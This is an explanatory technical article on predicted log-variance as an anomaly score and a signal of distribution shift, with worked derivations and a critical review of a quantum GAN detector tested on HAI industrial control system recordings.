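# Predicted log-variance as an early signal of distribution shift in anomaly detection

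## What is a predicted log-variance, and how can it score an anomaly?

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that differ so much from the rest that a different mechanism probably produced them. Banks use it to find card fraud, and operators of factories and computer networks use it to find faults and intrusions. Many detectors use a model to predict normal measurements and raise an alarm when a measurement does not match the prediction. Some of these models also output a predicted log-variance with each prediction, which is the logarithm of the variance the model assigns to that prediction. A high value means the prediction may be far off. In *Quantum Gated Recurrent GAN with Gaussian Uncertainty for Network Anomaly Detection*, Hammami, Cherkaoui and colleagues (2025) saw the predicted log-variance spike during attacks on an industrial control system and proposed sudden rises as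 early indicators of distributional shift.

Engineers usually train the model on records of normal operation, without any examples of anomalies, and then run it on new data. Anomalies such as attacks and breakdowns are rare, and the next one may not resemble any earlier one. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) warns in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, that a classifier trained to recognise one kind of foreign input will probably fail on other kinds.

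"Normal" then means whatever the training data contains. In *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, An and Cho (2015) used a well-known dataset of network connections and defined normal either as ordinary traffic only or as everything except the type of attack being tested. Under the second definition, some 3.9 million denial-of-service records counted as normal when the test was for probing attacks.

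A distribution shift is any change in the process that generates the inputs, harmful or harmless. Shifts and anomalies often occur together, but either can occur alone. A factory's change of supplier, or a cold January after a mild December, can shift the readings when nothing is wrong. A single garbled sensor reading can be an anomaly even though the process behind it hasn't changed. An intruder who holds a valve open for twenty minutes causes both a shift and an anomaly, while an intruder who plays back recorded normal readings causes an anomaly that hardly shows in the readings.

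Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are unlike those in the training data. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes far OOD inputs, which are easy to detect, from near OOD inputs, which lie close to the edge of the training data and are easily mistaken for normal inputs.

### Forecasting and reconstruction

Models of normal data come in two designs. A forecasting model predicts the next reading from earlier ones, for instance the last three readings of every sensor, so its input does not include the value being judged. Hammami and colleagues used a model of this type. A reconstruction model takes the value being judged as input and tries to reproduce it. The standard example is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. After training on normal data, it should reproduce normal inputs well and other inputs badly.

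A forecasting model predicts the log-variance at each time step only from earlier readings, so an anomaly cannot affect it until the step after the anomaly begins. In a reconstruction model, an anomalous value can change the log-variance predicted for that same value.

An and Cho used a variational autoencoder, which has two variances that are easy to confuse. The encoder outputs a mean and variance for the compact code, and the decoder outputs a mean and variance for the reconstructed value. The predicted log-variance is the logarithm of the decoder's variance, which is the one that concerns the observed value.

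### A network with two outputs

An ordinary regression network outputs one number, its prediction. To also get a variance, the designer adds a second output, called the variance head. The two outputs share the network's earlier layers and together describe a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The mean μ is the prediction, and the standard deviation σ estimates the typical size of its error. With several sensors, the network outputs one mean and one log-variance for each.

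Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, trace the current practice of predicting a mean and a variance with neural networks to two papers from 1994. Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added an auxiliary unit to a small network so that its error bars could vary with the input. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, let a network output the parameters of several Gaussians, which also covers cases where one input has more than one plausible answer.

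The network predicts the logarithm of the variance because a variance must be positive, while the network's raw output can be any real number. If the raw output is s = log σ², the variance is exp(s), which is positive for any s. Nix and Weigend got the same effect by using an exponential activation function on the unit that outputs the variance.

The other reason to predict the log-variance, s, is that the training loss divides by the variance, so a variance of zero breaks the computation. When the network outputs s, the loss multiplies by exp(−s) instead of dividing, as Kendall and Gal (2017) explain in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. More recently, *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a network for fusion plasma spectra that still predicts log-variance, with a separate value for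 every channel because the photon noise is concentrated at the edges of the spectrum.

With natural logarithms, a log-variance of −4.61 corresponds to a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a log-variance of 0 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1. Doubling the standard deviation adds 1.39 to the log-variance. Its value depends on the units of measurement, so a log-variance can be interpreted only by comparing it with the values that the same model gives on normal data.

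### The variance that minimises the loss

Nobody supplies the network with correct variances to learn from. It learns them through the loss function. Write e = y − μ for the residual, the difference between the observed value y and the predicted mean. The density that the model assigns to y is

p(y) = (2πσ²)^(−1/2) · exp(−e² / 2σ²)

Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant ½ log 2π leaves the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

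L = ½ (log σ² + e² / σ²)

The two terms pull against each other. A large variance shrinks the second term and raises the first; a small variance does the reverse. To find the balance, write v for σ², hold the residual fixed and differentiate. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) sets the steps out, and the result is

∂L/∂v = 1/(2v) − e²/(2v²) = (v − e²) / (2v²)

The derivative is negative when v is below the squared residual e² and positive when v is above it. Gradient descent therefore moves v toward e², where the derivative is zero.

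That is the answer for one observation. A network meets many similar inputs whose residuals differ, and since its output changes smoothly with the input it cannot match each squared residual separately. Averaging the derivative over everything that can happen at an input x replaces e² by its expected value, so the best variance is

σ²(x) = E[(y − μ(x))² | x]

The best predicted variance at a training input is the expected squared residual there. Nix and Weigend note that training the variance unit amounts to training a second network whose targets are the squared errors of the first. If the variance must be the same for every input, the optimum is the mean squared residual over the whole training set, as Bishop derives.

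Training penalizes a predicted variance that is too small more heavily than one that is too large by the same factor. If the expected squared residual is 0.01, the correct variance gives an average loss of −1.80, a variance ten times too large gives −1.10, and a variance ten times too small gives 1.55.

The result holds only for models that minimise this loss, and only where there are training data and the variance head is flexible enough to fit them. Away from the training data, the loss does not constrain the variance, and Detlefsen and colleagues show a simple case in which the variance fails to rise there. Hammami and colleagues trained their forecasting model with a different loss, so its log-variance need not correspond to the expected squared residual, even on normal data.

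A large network can also overfit, reproducing its training data exactly, noise included, so that every training residual goes to zero. The derivative above then becomes 1/(2v), which is always positive, so training drives the variance towards zero faster and faster. The exponential keeps the variance above zero but doesn't prevent this collapse, because s can still fall towards minus infinity. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes the collapse and avoids it by fitting the variance head after the mean, on data that the mean has not been fitted to.

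The fix is close to Nix and Weigend's original procedure, which trained the mean on one half of the data, then the variance on the other half, and then everything together. They had a second reason for this order. The loss gives less weight to points with a large variance, so the network can assign a large variance to a region it has not learned yet, and learning there stalls. How serious this problem is in modern networks is open to dispute. Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not encounter it, and they found that many existing methods did well after their variances were corrected using held-out data.

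The method can work well when its assumptions hold. Nix and Weigend tested it on an artificial curve with noise of known, varying strength. On 100,000 new points, 94.6% of the residuals fell within two predicted standard deviations, against 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. The predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual size of the errors, close to the 0.58 for the true standard deviation. Even the true value correlates only moderately because it gives the typical size of an error, while each individual error is a random draw.

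### Noise, ignorance and past errors

The expected squared residual is the sum of the noise in the data and the model's own error, which is the squared distance between its mean and the true mean. Nix and Weigend showed the effect of the model's error using recorded laser intensities, where the only noise was the known and uniform rounding of the measuring device. The predicted variance still differed between states of the laser because the network approximated its behaviour better in some states than in others.

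This does not quite fit the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Kendall and Gal give the example of a network that estimates distances from a photograph. The network can be confident about a textured scene with strong perspective lines but not about a blank wall, and more photographs of blank walls would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and it shrinks as the training set grows.

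The literature generally classes the predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty. That is roughly right, though the variance also absorbs whatever misfit remains on the training data. It does not measure epistemic uncertainty, which is how little the training data determine the prediction at a new input. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) states that a single network of this type captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty, and Kendall and Gal state that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify examples from outside the training data. Both statements count against using predicted variance as an early warning of distribution shift.

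A common way to estimate the epistemic part is to train several networks, often five, from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. Valdenegro-Toro calculates the total variance by adding the average of the predicted variances to the variance of the predicted means. For example, if two networks both predict a standard deviation of 0.1, with means of 0.3 and 0.7, the average predicted variance is 0.01 and the variance of the means is 0.04. The total is 0.05, and four fifths of it comes from the difference between the networks' means.

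Readers may also confuse the predicted variance with the observed variance of past errors. An engineer can compute the observed variance from the last hour's residuals without a variance head. It can rise only after large errors have occurred, whereas the predicted variance is computed from the current input alone. A detector can use both. The network of Hammami and colleagues outputs a log-variance, and their alarm threshold is the mean of nearby anomaly scores plus a multiple of their observed standard deviation.

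### Four ways to score

A predicted mean, a predicted variance and an observed value give four natural anomaly scores. For all four, higher values are more anomalous.

The simplest score is the log-variance alone, log σ². It ignores the observed value, so a forecasting model can compute it before the measurement arrives. Valdenegro-Toro lists the standard deviation of the output distribution, which ranks inputs in the same order as log σ², as a score for finding out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in regression. However, this recommendation appears under model uncertainty, so it assumes that the distribution includes epistemic uncertainty.

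The normalised residual, e²/σ², divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so an error of a given size counts more when the system is quiet than when it is noisy.

The Gaussian NLL, ½ (log σ² + e²/σ²), is half the sum of the log-variance and the normalised residual. It is the training loss, reused as an anomaly score. An and Cho's reconstruction probability is a related score. Their method draws several codes from the encoder, computes the density that the decoder assigns to the original value under each code, and averages these densities. A low average indicates an anomaly.

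The interval violation, max(0, |e| − κσ), is the amount by which the size of the residual exceeds κ predicted standard deviations. Hammami and colleagues use it as the first stage of their detector and give κ = 2 as an example, which corresponds to a 95% interval if the errors are Gaussian, though they often are not. On Nix and Weigend's laser data, only 88% of the residuals on new points fell within two predicted standard deviations, so about one normal point in eight would have counted as a violation.

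A small example shows how differently the four behave. Suppose a normal point has a residual of 0.1 and a predicted standard deviation of 0.1. Two anomalies both have a residual of 0.4, but the predicted standard deviation stays at 0.1 for one and rises to 0.4 for the other.

| Case | Residual | σ | Log-variance | Normalised residual | NLL (without constant) | Interval violation (κ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
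| Normal point | 0.1 | 0.1 | −4.61 | 1 | −1.80 | 0 |
| Anomaly, variance unchanged | 0.4 | 0.1 | −4.61 | 16 | 5.70 | 0.2 |
| Anomaly, variance raised | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.83 | 1 | −0.42 | 0 |

When the predicted variance does not change, the log-variance misses the anomaly, but the other three scores detect it. When the variance rises in step with the error, the log-variance jumps, but the normalised residual and the interval violation are exactly the same as for the normal point. Any score that divides by the variance or subtracts it will miss the anomaly in this second case, because the larger variance offsets the larger error.

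The standard deviation need not rise all the way for this to happen. With κ = 2, the interval violation is already zero once the standard deviation has doubled to 0.2, because the interval then extends to 0.4.

The NLL falls in between. In the raised case it drops from 5.70 to −0.42, so most of the anomaly signal is gone, but it stays above the normal point's −1.80 because it still includes the log-variance term. For a residual of 0.4, −0.42 is the lowest NLL that any variance can give, since the minimum is at σ = 0.4, where the derivative is zero.

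An and Cho noted this mechanism in 2015 and considered it an advantage, because a variable with a large variance can differ widely from its reconstruction and still count as normal. This is useful for a sensor that is noisy in ordinary operation, since a detector that ignored the noise would raise frequent false alarms. However, a normal but noisy state with residual 0.4 and standard deviation 0.4 gets the same four scores as the anomaly in the last row. Whether dividing by the variance helps or hurts therefore depends on why the variance is high.

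### Comparing scores with AUROC

Researchers usually compare anomaly scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs falsely flagged as the alarm threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

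We can compute an AUROC for the worked example if we assume that all normal points have a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 and that their residuals are Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The anomalies still have a residual of 0.4.

| Score | AUROC, variance unchanged | AUROC, variance raised |
|---|---|---|
| Log-variance | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Normalised residual | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| NLL | 1.00 | 0.95 |
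| Interval violation (κ = 2) | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The interval violation performs slightly below chance in the raised case because the anomalies all score zero, while about one normal point in twenty scores above zero. The AUROC of 0.68 somewhat overstates how well the normalised residual detects anomalies. If the anomalous residuals had a standard deviation of 0.4, as the raised variance implies, normal and anomalous points would have identical distributions of normalised residuals, and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. More generally, the normalised residual cannot separate anomalies from normal points if the model's variance tracks its errors perfectly on both.

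AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, so a high value does not guarantee that a given threshold works well or that every anomaly gets a high score. Valdenegro-Toro trained a classifier on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, using the spread of its class probabilities as the score. The AUROC was 0.97, but some of the clothing pictures still had very low uncertainty.

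## What did the study that proposed the early signal show?

Hammami and colleagues built a detector that found most of the attacks in recordings from a small industrial test plant. They report a score of 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for the better of two earlier neural networks. Their only evidence that the log-variance gives early warning is one scatter plot in which high values coincide with attacks. They did not measure how well the log-variance alone separates attacks from normal operation, or when it rises relative to the start of an attack.

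### From a window of readings to an alarm

The model is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial data, and the critic scores how real a piece of data looks. Training adjusts the generator so that its output scores higher, and the critic so that it scores real data above artificial data.

The generator, a forecasting model, works in five steps:

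1. The generator takes in the last three readings of 16 sensors.
2. A recurrent unit, which carries a memory from one reading to the next, condenses them into a summary.
3. Two parallel output layers turn the summary into a mean μ and a log-variance log σ² for each sensor.
4. The program draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each sensor and computes a sample, x̂ = μ + σε.
5. The critic scores the sample.

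The critic is of the Wasserstein type, so it outputs an unbounded score. The gap between its average scores for real and generated data estimates a distance between the two distributions. A penalty keeps the score from changing too steeply, which would make the estimate invalid.

Both networks contain small quantum circuits. An ordinary layer compresses the input to a few numbers, which set the rotation angles of five or six quantum bits (the paper gives both figures). Measuring the circuit yields one average value between −1 and 1 per quantum bit, and another ordinary layer combines these values into the output. Because so few quantum bits cannot hold the whole input, the circuit receives it in portions, a technique called successive data injection. The team trained both networks on an ordinary computer that simulated the circuits. If the last layer is linear, as the paper describes it,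 the log-variance is a weighted sum of a few bounded values plus a constant, so it cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however unusual the input is.

Detection has two stages. The detector first computes the interval violation for each sensor and averages the three largest. If this average is below a threshold, the detector treats the reading as normal. Otherwise, it adds together two other scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: the average of the three largest squared residuals, and the critic's score with its sign reversed. It raises an alarm if this sum exceeds a second threshold.

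In this scheme, the log-variance enters the gate through the term −κσ and has no score of its own. A higher variance therefore makes the gate less likely to open, and a spike in log-variance cannot raise an alarm without a large residual.

A rising variance might still help in the second stage, but only after the gate has opened. A larger σ scatters the samples more widely, and the critic may score scattered samples as less realistic.

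The critic scores the generated sample at this point and not the measured value, which is unusual. Its part of the anomaly score therefore depends only on earlier readings and the random draw. In the group's previous detector, the discriminator (the counterpart of the critic) evaluated the measured value together with the window before it, and the generator predicted a single value for each feature and no variance. *Enhancing Network Anomaly Detection with Quantum GANs and Successive Data Injection* (Hammami, Cherkaoui and Wang, 2025) tested that detector on network traffic.

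The earlier GAN had 80 trainable parameters and used two traffic features. On one day's recording that included a denial-of-service attack, it reached an F1 score of 0.98. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of attack points detected. The discriminator alone detected only 35% of the attack points. The generator's squared error alone detected all of them, but its precision and accuracy were both 0.26, so it must have flagged nearly every point. The two papers use different data and metrics, so comparing them does not show whether adding a variance head helped.

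### The recordings

The data come from HAI, a testbed in South Korea that joins a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment rig through a simulator of two kinds of power station. *Two ICS Security Datasets and Anomaly Detection Contest*, by the testbed's makers, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2021), describes version 21.03, the one Hammami and colleagues name. In normal operation, a scheduler changes the plant's set points (the target values for pressure, water level, flow and temperature) ten times a day. In the attacks, a script forges set points or valve commands and later restores them. In eight of the 27 listed attack scenarios, the script also tries to hold or repeat an earlier sensor reading to hide the effect. One of these closes the boiler's pressure valve while the pressure sensor keeps showing its previous value.

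Hammami and colleagues report 86 features and 38 attacks, which last from 154 to 2,880 seconds. They count 15 attacks as stealthy because they replay recorded sensor values. These figures do not match version 21.03, for which Shin and colleagues give 78 data points and 50 attacks. The official download page, icsdataset's *HAI (HIL-based Augmented ICS) Security Dataset*, lists 38 attacks and 59 data points for version 20.07, and 86 data points for versions 22.04 and 23.05. Hammami and colleagues also say the plant was recorded 59 times per second, but they seem to have misread the same page, where 59 is the number of values recorded each second. They cite the paper on the first version, *HAI 1.0*, from 2020, as their data source.

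So it is unclear which recordings the study used. This matters for any comparison with other detectors, because some versions are harder than others. According to icsdataset, the attacks in version 22.04 are about four times as hard to detect as those in version 21.03, based on the baseline models' scores in two contests.

The team trained only on normal recordings. Simulating quantum circuits is slow, so they cut the recordings into windows, sorted these into 300 groups of similar windows, and trained on the average window of each group. Version 21.03 has 352 hours of normal operation at one reading per second, which makes about 420,000 windows of three readings, or about 1,400 per group. Averaging so many windows removes much of the random noise in the readings, and noise is a large part of what a predicted variance normally reflects. The team argue that the random draw in the generator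 makes up for some of the lost variety.

The generator learned without attack labels, but the team used labels for the rest of the design. They set aside a third of the attack recordings, with labels, as validation data for choosing the number of groups and the 16 sensors. They ranked sensors by how well each helped a classifier sort the data into classes. They also derived a window length from the labelled durations of the attacks. The other two thirds of the attack recordings stayed unseen until the final test, which is sound practice for tuning a detector. However, the operator of a plant that has never been attacked could not choose sensors this way. The log-variance in the scatter plot is also an average over sensors that the team picked because they help to reveal attacks.

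### What the training loss rewards

In the notation of the previous section, the generator's loss is

L = −E[D(x̂)] + E[σ²] + λ · ½ E[σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²]

where D is the critic's score and λ is a weight that the designer sets. The critic term rewards samples that look real. The next term is a plain penalty on the variance. The last is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and here it measures how far the predicted Gaussian is from one with mean 0 and variance 1. The KL term made training more stable. But it pulls the variance towards 1, which is far too wide for readings that the team had scaled to run from 0 to 1, so they added the variance penalty to pull it back down.

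This loss does not include the measured value y, so unlike the Gaussian NLL, it has no term that compares the variance with the squared residual. Real readings influence the generator only through the critic.

Hammami and colleagues do not work out what variance their two penalties favour, but it follows from the loss in a few lines. Leave out the critic, write v for σ², and keep only the terms that contain v:

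v + (λ/2)(v − log v)

The derivative is 1 + λ/2 − λ/(2v), which is zero at

v = λ / (2 + λ)

This formula does not contain x, so the two penalties on their own give every input the same variance, which the designer sets by choosing λ.

| λ | σ² | σ | log σ² | Half-width of the interval (κ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.07 | −5.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.22 | −3.04 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.58 | −1.10 | 1.15 |

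At λ = 0.1, a reading would have to miss the prediction by 0.44, almost half the sensor's range, before it counted as a violation. At λ = 1, almost nothing would count. The team's list of settings omits both λ and κ, so these figures are illustrations, not values from the trained model.

The critic can shift the variance away from this constant. For a single sensor and a small σ, the average score of the samples is roughly D(μ) + ½σ²D″(μ), where D″ is the curvature of the critic's score. Including this term changes the optimal variance to λ / (2 + λ − D″), as long as D″ is below 2 + λ. The variance therefore shrinks if the score peaks at the predicted mean, where the curvature is negative, and grows if the score curves upwards there. Training therefore pushes the variance to differ between inputs only to the extent that the critic's curvature differs.

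In principle, a critic can train a generator to produce samples with the right spread. If the critic received each window together with the reading after it, it could compare the distribution of generated samples with the real one and penalise a spread that was too narrow or too wide. The discriminator of the earlier GAN did receive the window. In the later paper's formulas, the critic receives one reading at a time, real or generated, without the window before it. If the program works this way, a forecast can score well by resembling normal readings in general, even when it is a poor prediction of the next one. The critic's recurrent unit could supply the missing context if it retains earlier readings, but Hammami and colleagues do not state whether it does.

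With or without such a memory, the loss does not train the model to predict high variance on abnormal inputs, because the penalties and the critic act only on windows of normal operation.

### A metric that gives no credit for speed

Hammami and colleagues judge detectors with two metrics designed for intervals, eTaP (a form of precision) and eTaR (a form of recall). TaF1 is the harmonic mean of the two. They use these metrics because the attacks last many minutes, and counting correct and incorrect seconds would let one long attack outweigh several short ones.

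The documentation of faster-etapr, a program that computes these metrics, defines an alarm as an unbroken run of flagged moments. An attack counts as detected if correct alarms cover at least a minimum share of it, and an alarm counts as correct if at least a minimum share of it falls within detected attacks. A detected attack scores half a point plus half of the share that the alarms cover, and a missed attack scores zero. eTaR is the average score over all attacks. Alarms are scored the same way, using the share of each alarm that lies inside an attack, and eTaP is their average score, with long alarms weighted more heavily.

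Suppose an attack lasts from second 100 to second 200, and the minimum shares are 10% of the attack and 50% of the alarm. Five possible alarms would score as follows.

| Alarm (seconds) | eTaP | eTaR | TaF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200, exact | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100–180, stops early | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 120–200, starts late | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 80–200, starts before the attack | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
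| 40–140, mostly before the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An alarm that starts 20 seconds late gets the same score as one that starts on time and stops 20 seconds early. An alarm that comes mostly before the attack scores zero, though it might be the most useful of the five to an operator.

The eTaP of 0.93 that Hammami and colleagues report means that the alarms lay mostly inside attacks. The alarms could have started at any point during an attack, so the score does not support their interpretation of it as evidence of "prompt detection capability". *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) compared twenty metrics for anomaly detection in time series and classed the F-score built from eTaP and eTaR among those that do not value early detection.

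### The scores, and how far to trust the comparison

The last column of this table recomputes TaF1 from the eTaP and eTaR that the paper gives.

| Detector | eTaP | eTaR | TaF1 as printed | TaF1 recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum GAN, noiseless simulation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Quantum GAN, noisy simulation | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Recurrent network, RNNv1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
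| Recurrent network, RNNv2 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Cluster likelihood | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The cluster-likelihood method fits a Gaussian to each group of training windows and flags points that are improbable under it. A naive forecast that repeats the previous reading scored 0.04.

The scores printed for the two recurrent networks are inconsistent with the other columns. Each score should be the harmonic mean of its two components, which always lies between them, but 0.83 is below both 0.90 and 0.84, and 0.78 is above both 0.75 and 0.69. If the components are correct, the quantum GAN's lead over the better network shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02.

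The team also copied the results for the recurrent networks from an earlier paper rather than retraining them. Those networks may have used a different version of the data, different sensors or a different rule for raising alarms, and any of these could account for a gap of a few hundredths.

A contest held by the makers of HAI in 2020 gives a stronger comparison. It used a raw version of the 21.03 data and the same family of metrics, and 311 teams submitted results. Shin and colleagues report that a simple recurrent network, which they provided as a starting point, scored 0.84 and came 156th. The top seven teams all built on that network and scored between 0.91 and 0.94 when the organisers reran their code. The contest used its own metric settings and data split, so 0.89 does not translate directly into a rank, but it is not the highest score reported for this plant. Shin and colleagues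 thought that cleaning the data and processing the errors had influenced the scores more than the choice of model. The quantum GAN's moving threshold is one way of processing the errors.

The results also do not show that the quantum circuits helped, because the team did not test the same GAN with ordinary layers in their place. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, stress that comparing whole models cannot show that a gain came from the quantum part. They also tried to recover false-alarm and detection rates from 21 articles on quantum intrusion detection, but could recover both together from only five. Similarly, an operator cannot work out from TaF1 how many false alarms to expect in a day.

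### What each part of the detector contributes

The ablation, a test of parts of the detector separately, comes closest to showing what the predicted variance is useful for.

| Configuration | eTaP | eTaR | TaF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Interval violation only | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Squared residual only ("reconstruction") | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Critic only | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

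The interval violation accounts for nearly all of the full detector's performance. The second stage can only cancel alarms that the gate has let through, and it appears to cancel a few false ones, which raises eTaP by 0.02 and leaves eTaR unchanged. Hammami and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.01 in TaF1 may be due to chance.

The larger gap in TaF1, between 0.88 for the interval violation and 0.78 for the squared residual, is the study's best evidence that the predicted variance is useful. Both scores start from the same residuals, but only the interval violation uses σ, as a margin of tolerance. However, its success suggests that the variance did not keep pace with the errors during attacks, because otherwise the errors would have stayed within the margin. The log-variance may well have risen during attacks, but the good TaF1 came despite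 any such rise, which would have widened the margin and made attacks harder to detect.

It is uncertain whether σ is useful even as a margin. Squaring exaggerates the largest errors, and because the threshold depends on the standard deviation of nearby scores, a few huge values can raise it above the other scores in an attack. That alone could lower the recall of the squared residual. The ablation did not include a run with a fixed margin for each sensor in place of σ, which would have shown whether a variance that changes with the input adds anything.

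The critic's score doesn't use the current measurement and depends on the same earlier readings as the log-variance. It still detected a good part of the attacks (though its TaF1 should be 0.72 by the harmonic-mean formula, not 0.77), so the earlier readings contain usable information. That is less surprising given the length of the attacks. The shortest lasts 154 seconds and the window holds three readings, so for nearly all of an attack, the window contains only readings taken under attack. The result doesn't show whether such a signal can come before the error.

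### The plot behind the early-warning claim

The scatter plot shows the log-variance at each moment of the test, averaged over the sensors and rescaled, with red squares around the moments that fall within attacks. Hammami and colleagues see a clear correlation in the plot and write that the generator "consistently outputs higher uncertainty" during attacks. They base their early-warning claim on this reading.

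The study reports no correlation coefficient or AUROC, and it does not count how many attacks came with a spike or how many spikes came without an attack. The ablation has no row for the log-variance alone, although the program already computes it at every step and scoring it would have taken little extra work. The plot is not broken down by type of attack, so it is unknown whether the log-variance rose during the 15 stealthy attacks, in which the forged readings are designed to look normal.

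A plot of this kind can look convincing even when the rate of false alarms is serious. Suppose a threshold on the log-variance catches 80% of the moments under attack but also flags 2% of normal moments. The red squares would cluster near the top, with other points thinly scattered among them. At one reading per second, those other points would add up to almost half an hour of false alarms a day.

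The claim that the signal is early has the least support. Testing it would require recording when the log-variance first crossed a threshold in each attack and comparing that time with the start of the attack and the first alarm from the residual. The study reports no such times. The plot shows that the log-variance was high during attacks, but a signal that rose only after the residual had already revealed the attack could produce the same plot.

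### On a real quantum computer

The team also ran the trained detector on IBM's quantum hardware, where each operation has some chance of error. The model trained in a noiseless simulation, which had scored 0.89, failed there. Its anomaly score showed no relation to the attacks and mostly followed fluctuations in the hardware.

They had also trained a model in a simulation that inserted random errors into the circuits. This one worked on the hardware, with a TaF1 of 0.974, but the team tested it on a single fragment of the recordings, chosen because it contained a known attack. The fragment was evidently easy, since the noiseless model scored 0.992 on it in simulation and 0.89 on the whole test. Over the full set of attacks, in simulation, the model that worked on the hardware scored only 0.78, so no single model both reached 0.89 and worked on a real quantum computer.

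The hardware results cover the combined anomaly score but not the log-variance. They therefore don't show whether random errors in the circuit would make the log-variance jump on their own, which would cause false warnings specific to this design.

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the study or a separate test of its log-variance claim. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical GANs for the Generation of Adversarial Network Flows* (Paudel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) cites the study in passing and uses successive data injection for a different purpose, generating artificial attack traffic that can evade intrusion detectors.

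## Why would the variance rise on unfamiliar inputs?

The Gaussian NLL constrains the predicted variance only near the training data, so elsewhere the variance depends on how the network extrapolates. Theory and experiments support two patterns. The variance may drift towards a fixed value, usually a fairly high one, or it may grow or shrink without limit.

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, show that training may not determine how a network behaves between its training inputs. They trained 100 small networks, which differed only in their random seeds, on two inputs, 0 and 1, with the answers 0 and 1. All the networks predicted well at 0 and 1, but each behaved differently in between. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs, which spread them into the gap, made the networks much more predictable there.

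The gap in this experiment lies between two familiar inputs, so the output can be arbitrary even when the input isn't extreme. A plant under attack could produce such an input if every sensor stayed within its usual range but the combination of readings was new.

### A variance that does not rise

Detlefsen and colleagues demonstrate the problem for a variance head with artificial data:

y = x sin x + 0.3 ε₁ + 0.3 x ε₂

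Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and x lies between 0 and 10. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3√(1 + x²), which grows from 0.3 at x = 0 to about 3.0 at x = 10. One network predicts the mean and another predicts the variance. Both were fitted by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL).

The predicted mean was almost perfect in the region covered by the data, but the predicted variance was much too small there. The variance did not rise outside that region, even though the predicted mean was poor.

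For an early-warning signal, a variance that fails to rise outside the training data is a worse fault than one that is wrong only in scale. The log-variance on its own only ranks inputs, and multiplying every variance by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. Jordahn and colleagues found that networks whose variances had shrunk almost to zero often still ranked them correctly. Rescaling can't correct a variance that fails to rise on unfamiliar inputs.

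Sources disagree about how common the first fault is. Detlefsen and colleagues found it again in more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, where an ordinary network that predicts a mean and a variance severely underestimated the spread between years. However, *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) describes the uncertainty of such networks as generally accurate near the training data and unreliable elsewhere.

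### Why a variance is harder to learn than a mean

Detlefsen and colleagues attribute the underestimate to how little information each observation provides about the variance. A single observation is enough for a rough estimate of the mean, but not for any estimate of the variance unless the mean is already known, because the network can set its predicted mean to the observed value and leave a residual of zero.

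The network therefore needs several observations at similar inputs to learn a variance. But networks usually train on mini-batches, small random subsets of the data. If a point has no near neighbour in its batch, all its information goes into the mean. Near neighbours are much harder to find with dozens of sensors than with one input variable.

Squared residuals are also strongly skewed. With Gaussian noise, 68% of them are smaller than the true variance, and a few large ones raise the average. A variance estimated from a few points is therefore too low more often than it is too high. The weighting described earlier adds a bias towards points with a small variance.

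To explain why the variance stays low outside the data, Detlefsen and colleagues consider a likelihood in which each training point is weighted by its distance from the input. Far from all the data, every weight is close to zero, so the data give no basis for preferring one value of y to another. This suggests that the distribution should be very wide. An ordinary variance head has no such weights, so the team had to design the network to widen the distribution far from the data.

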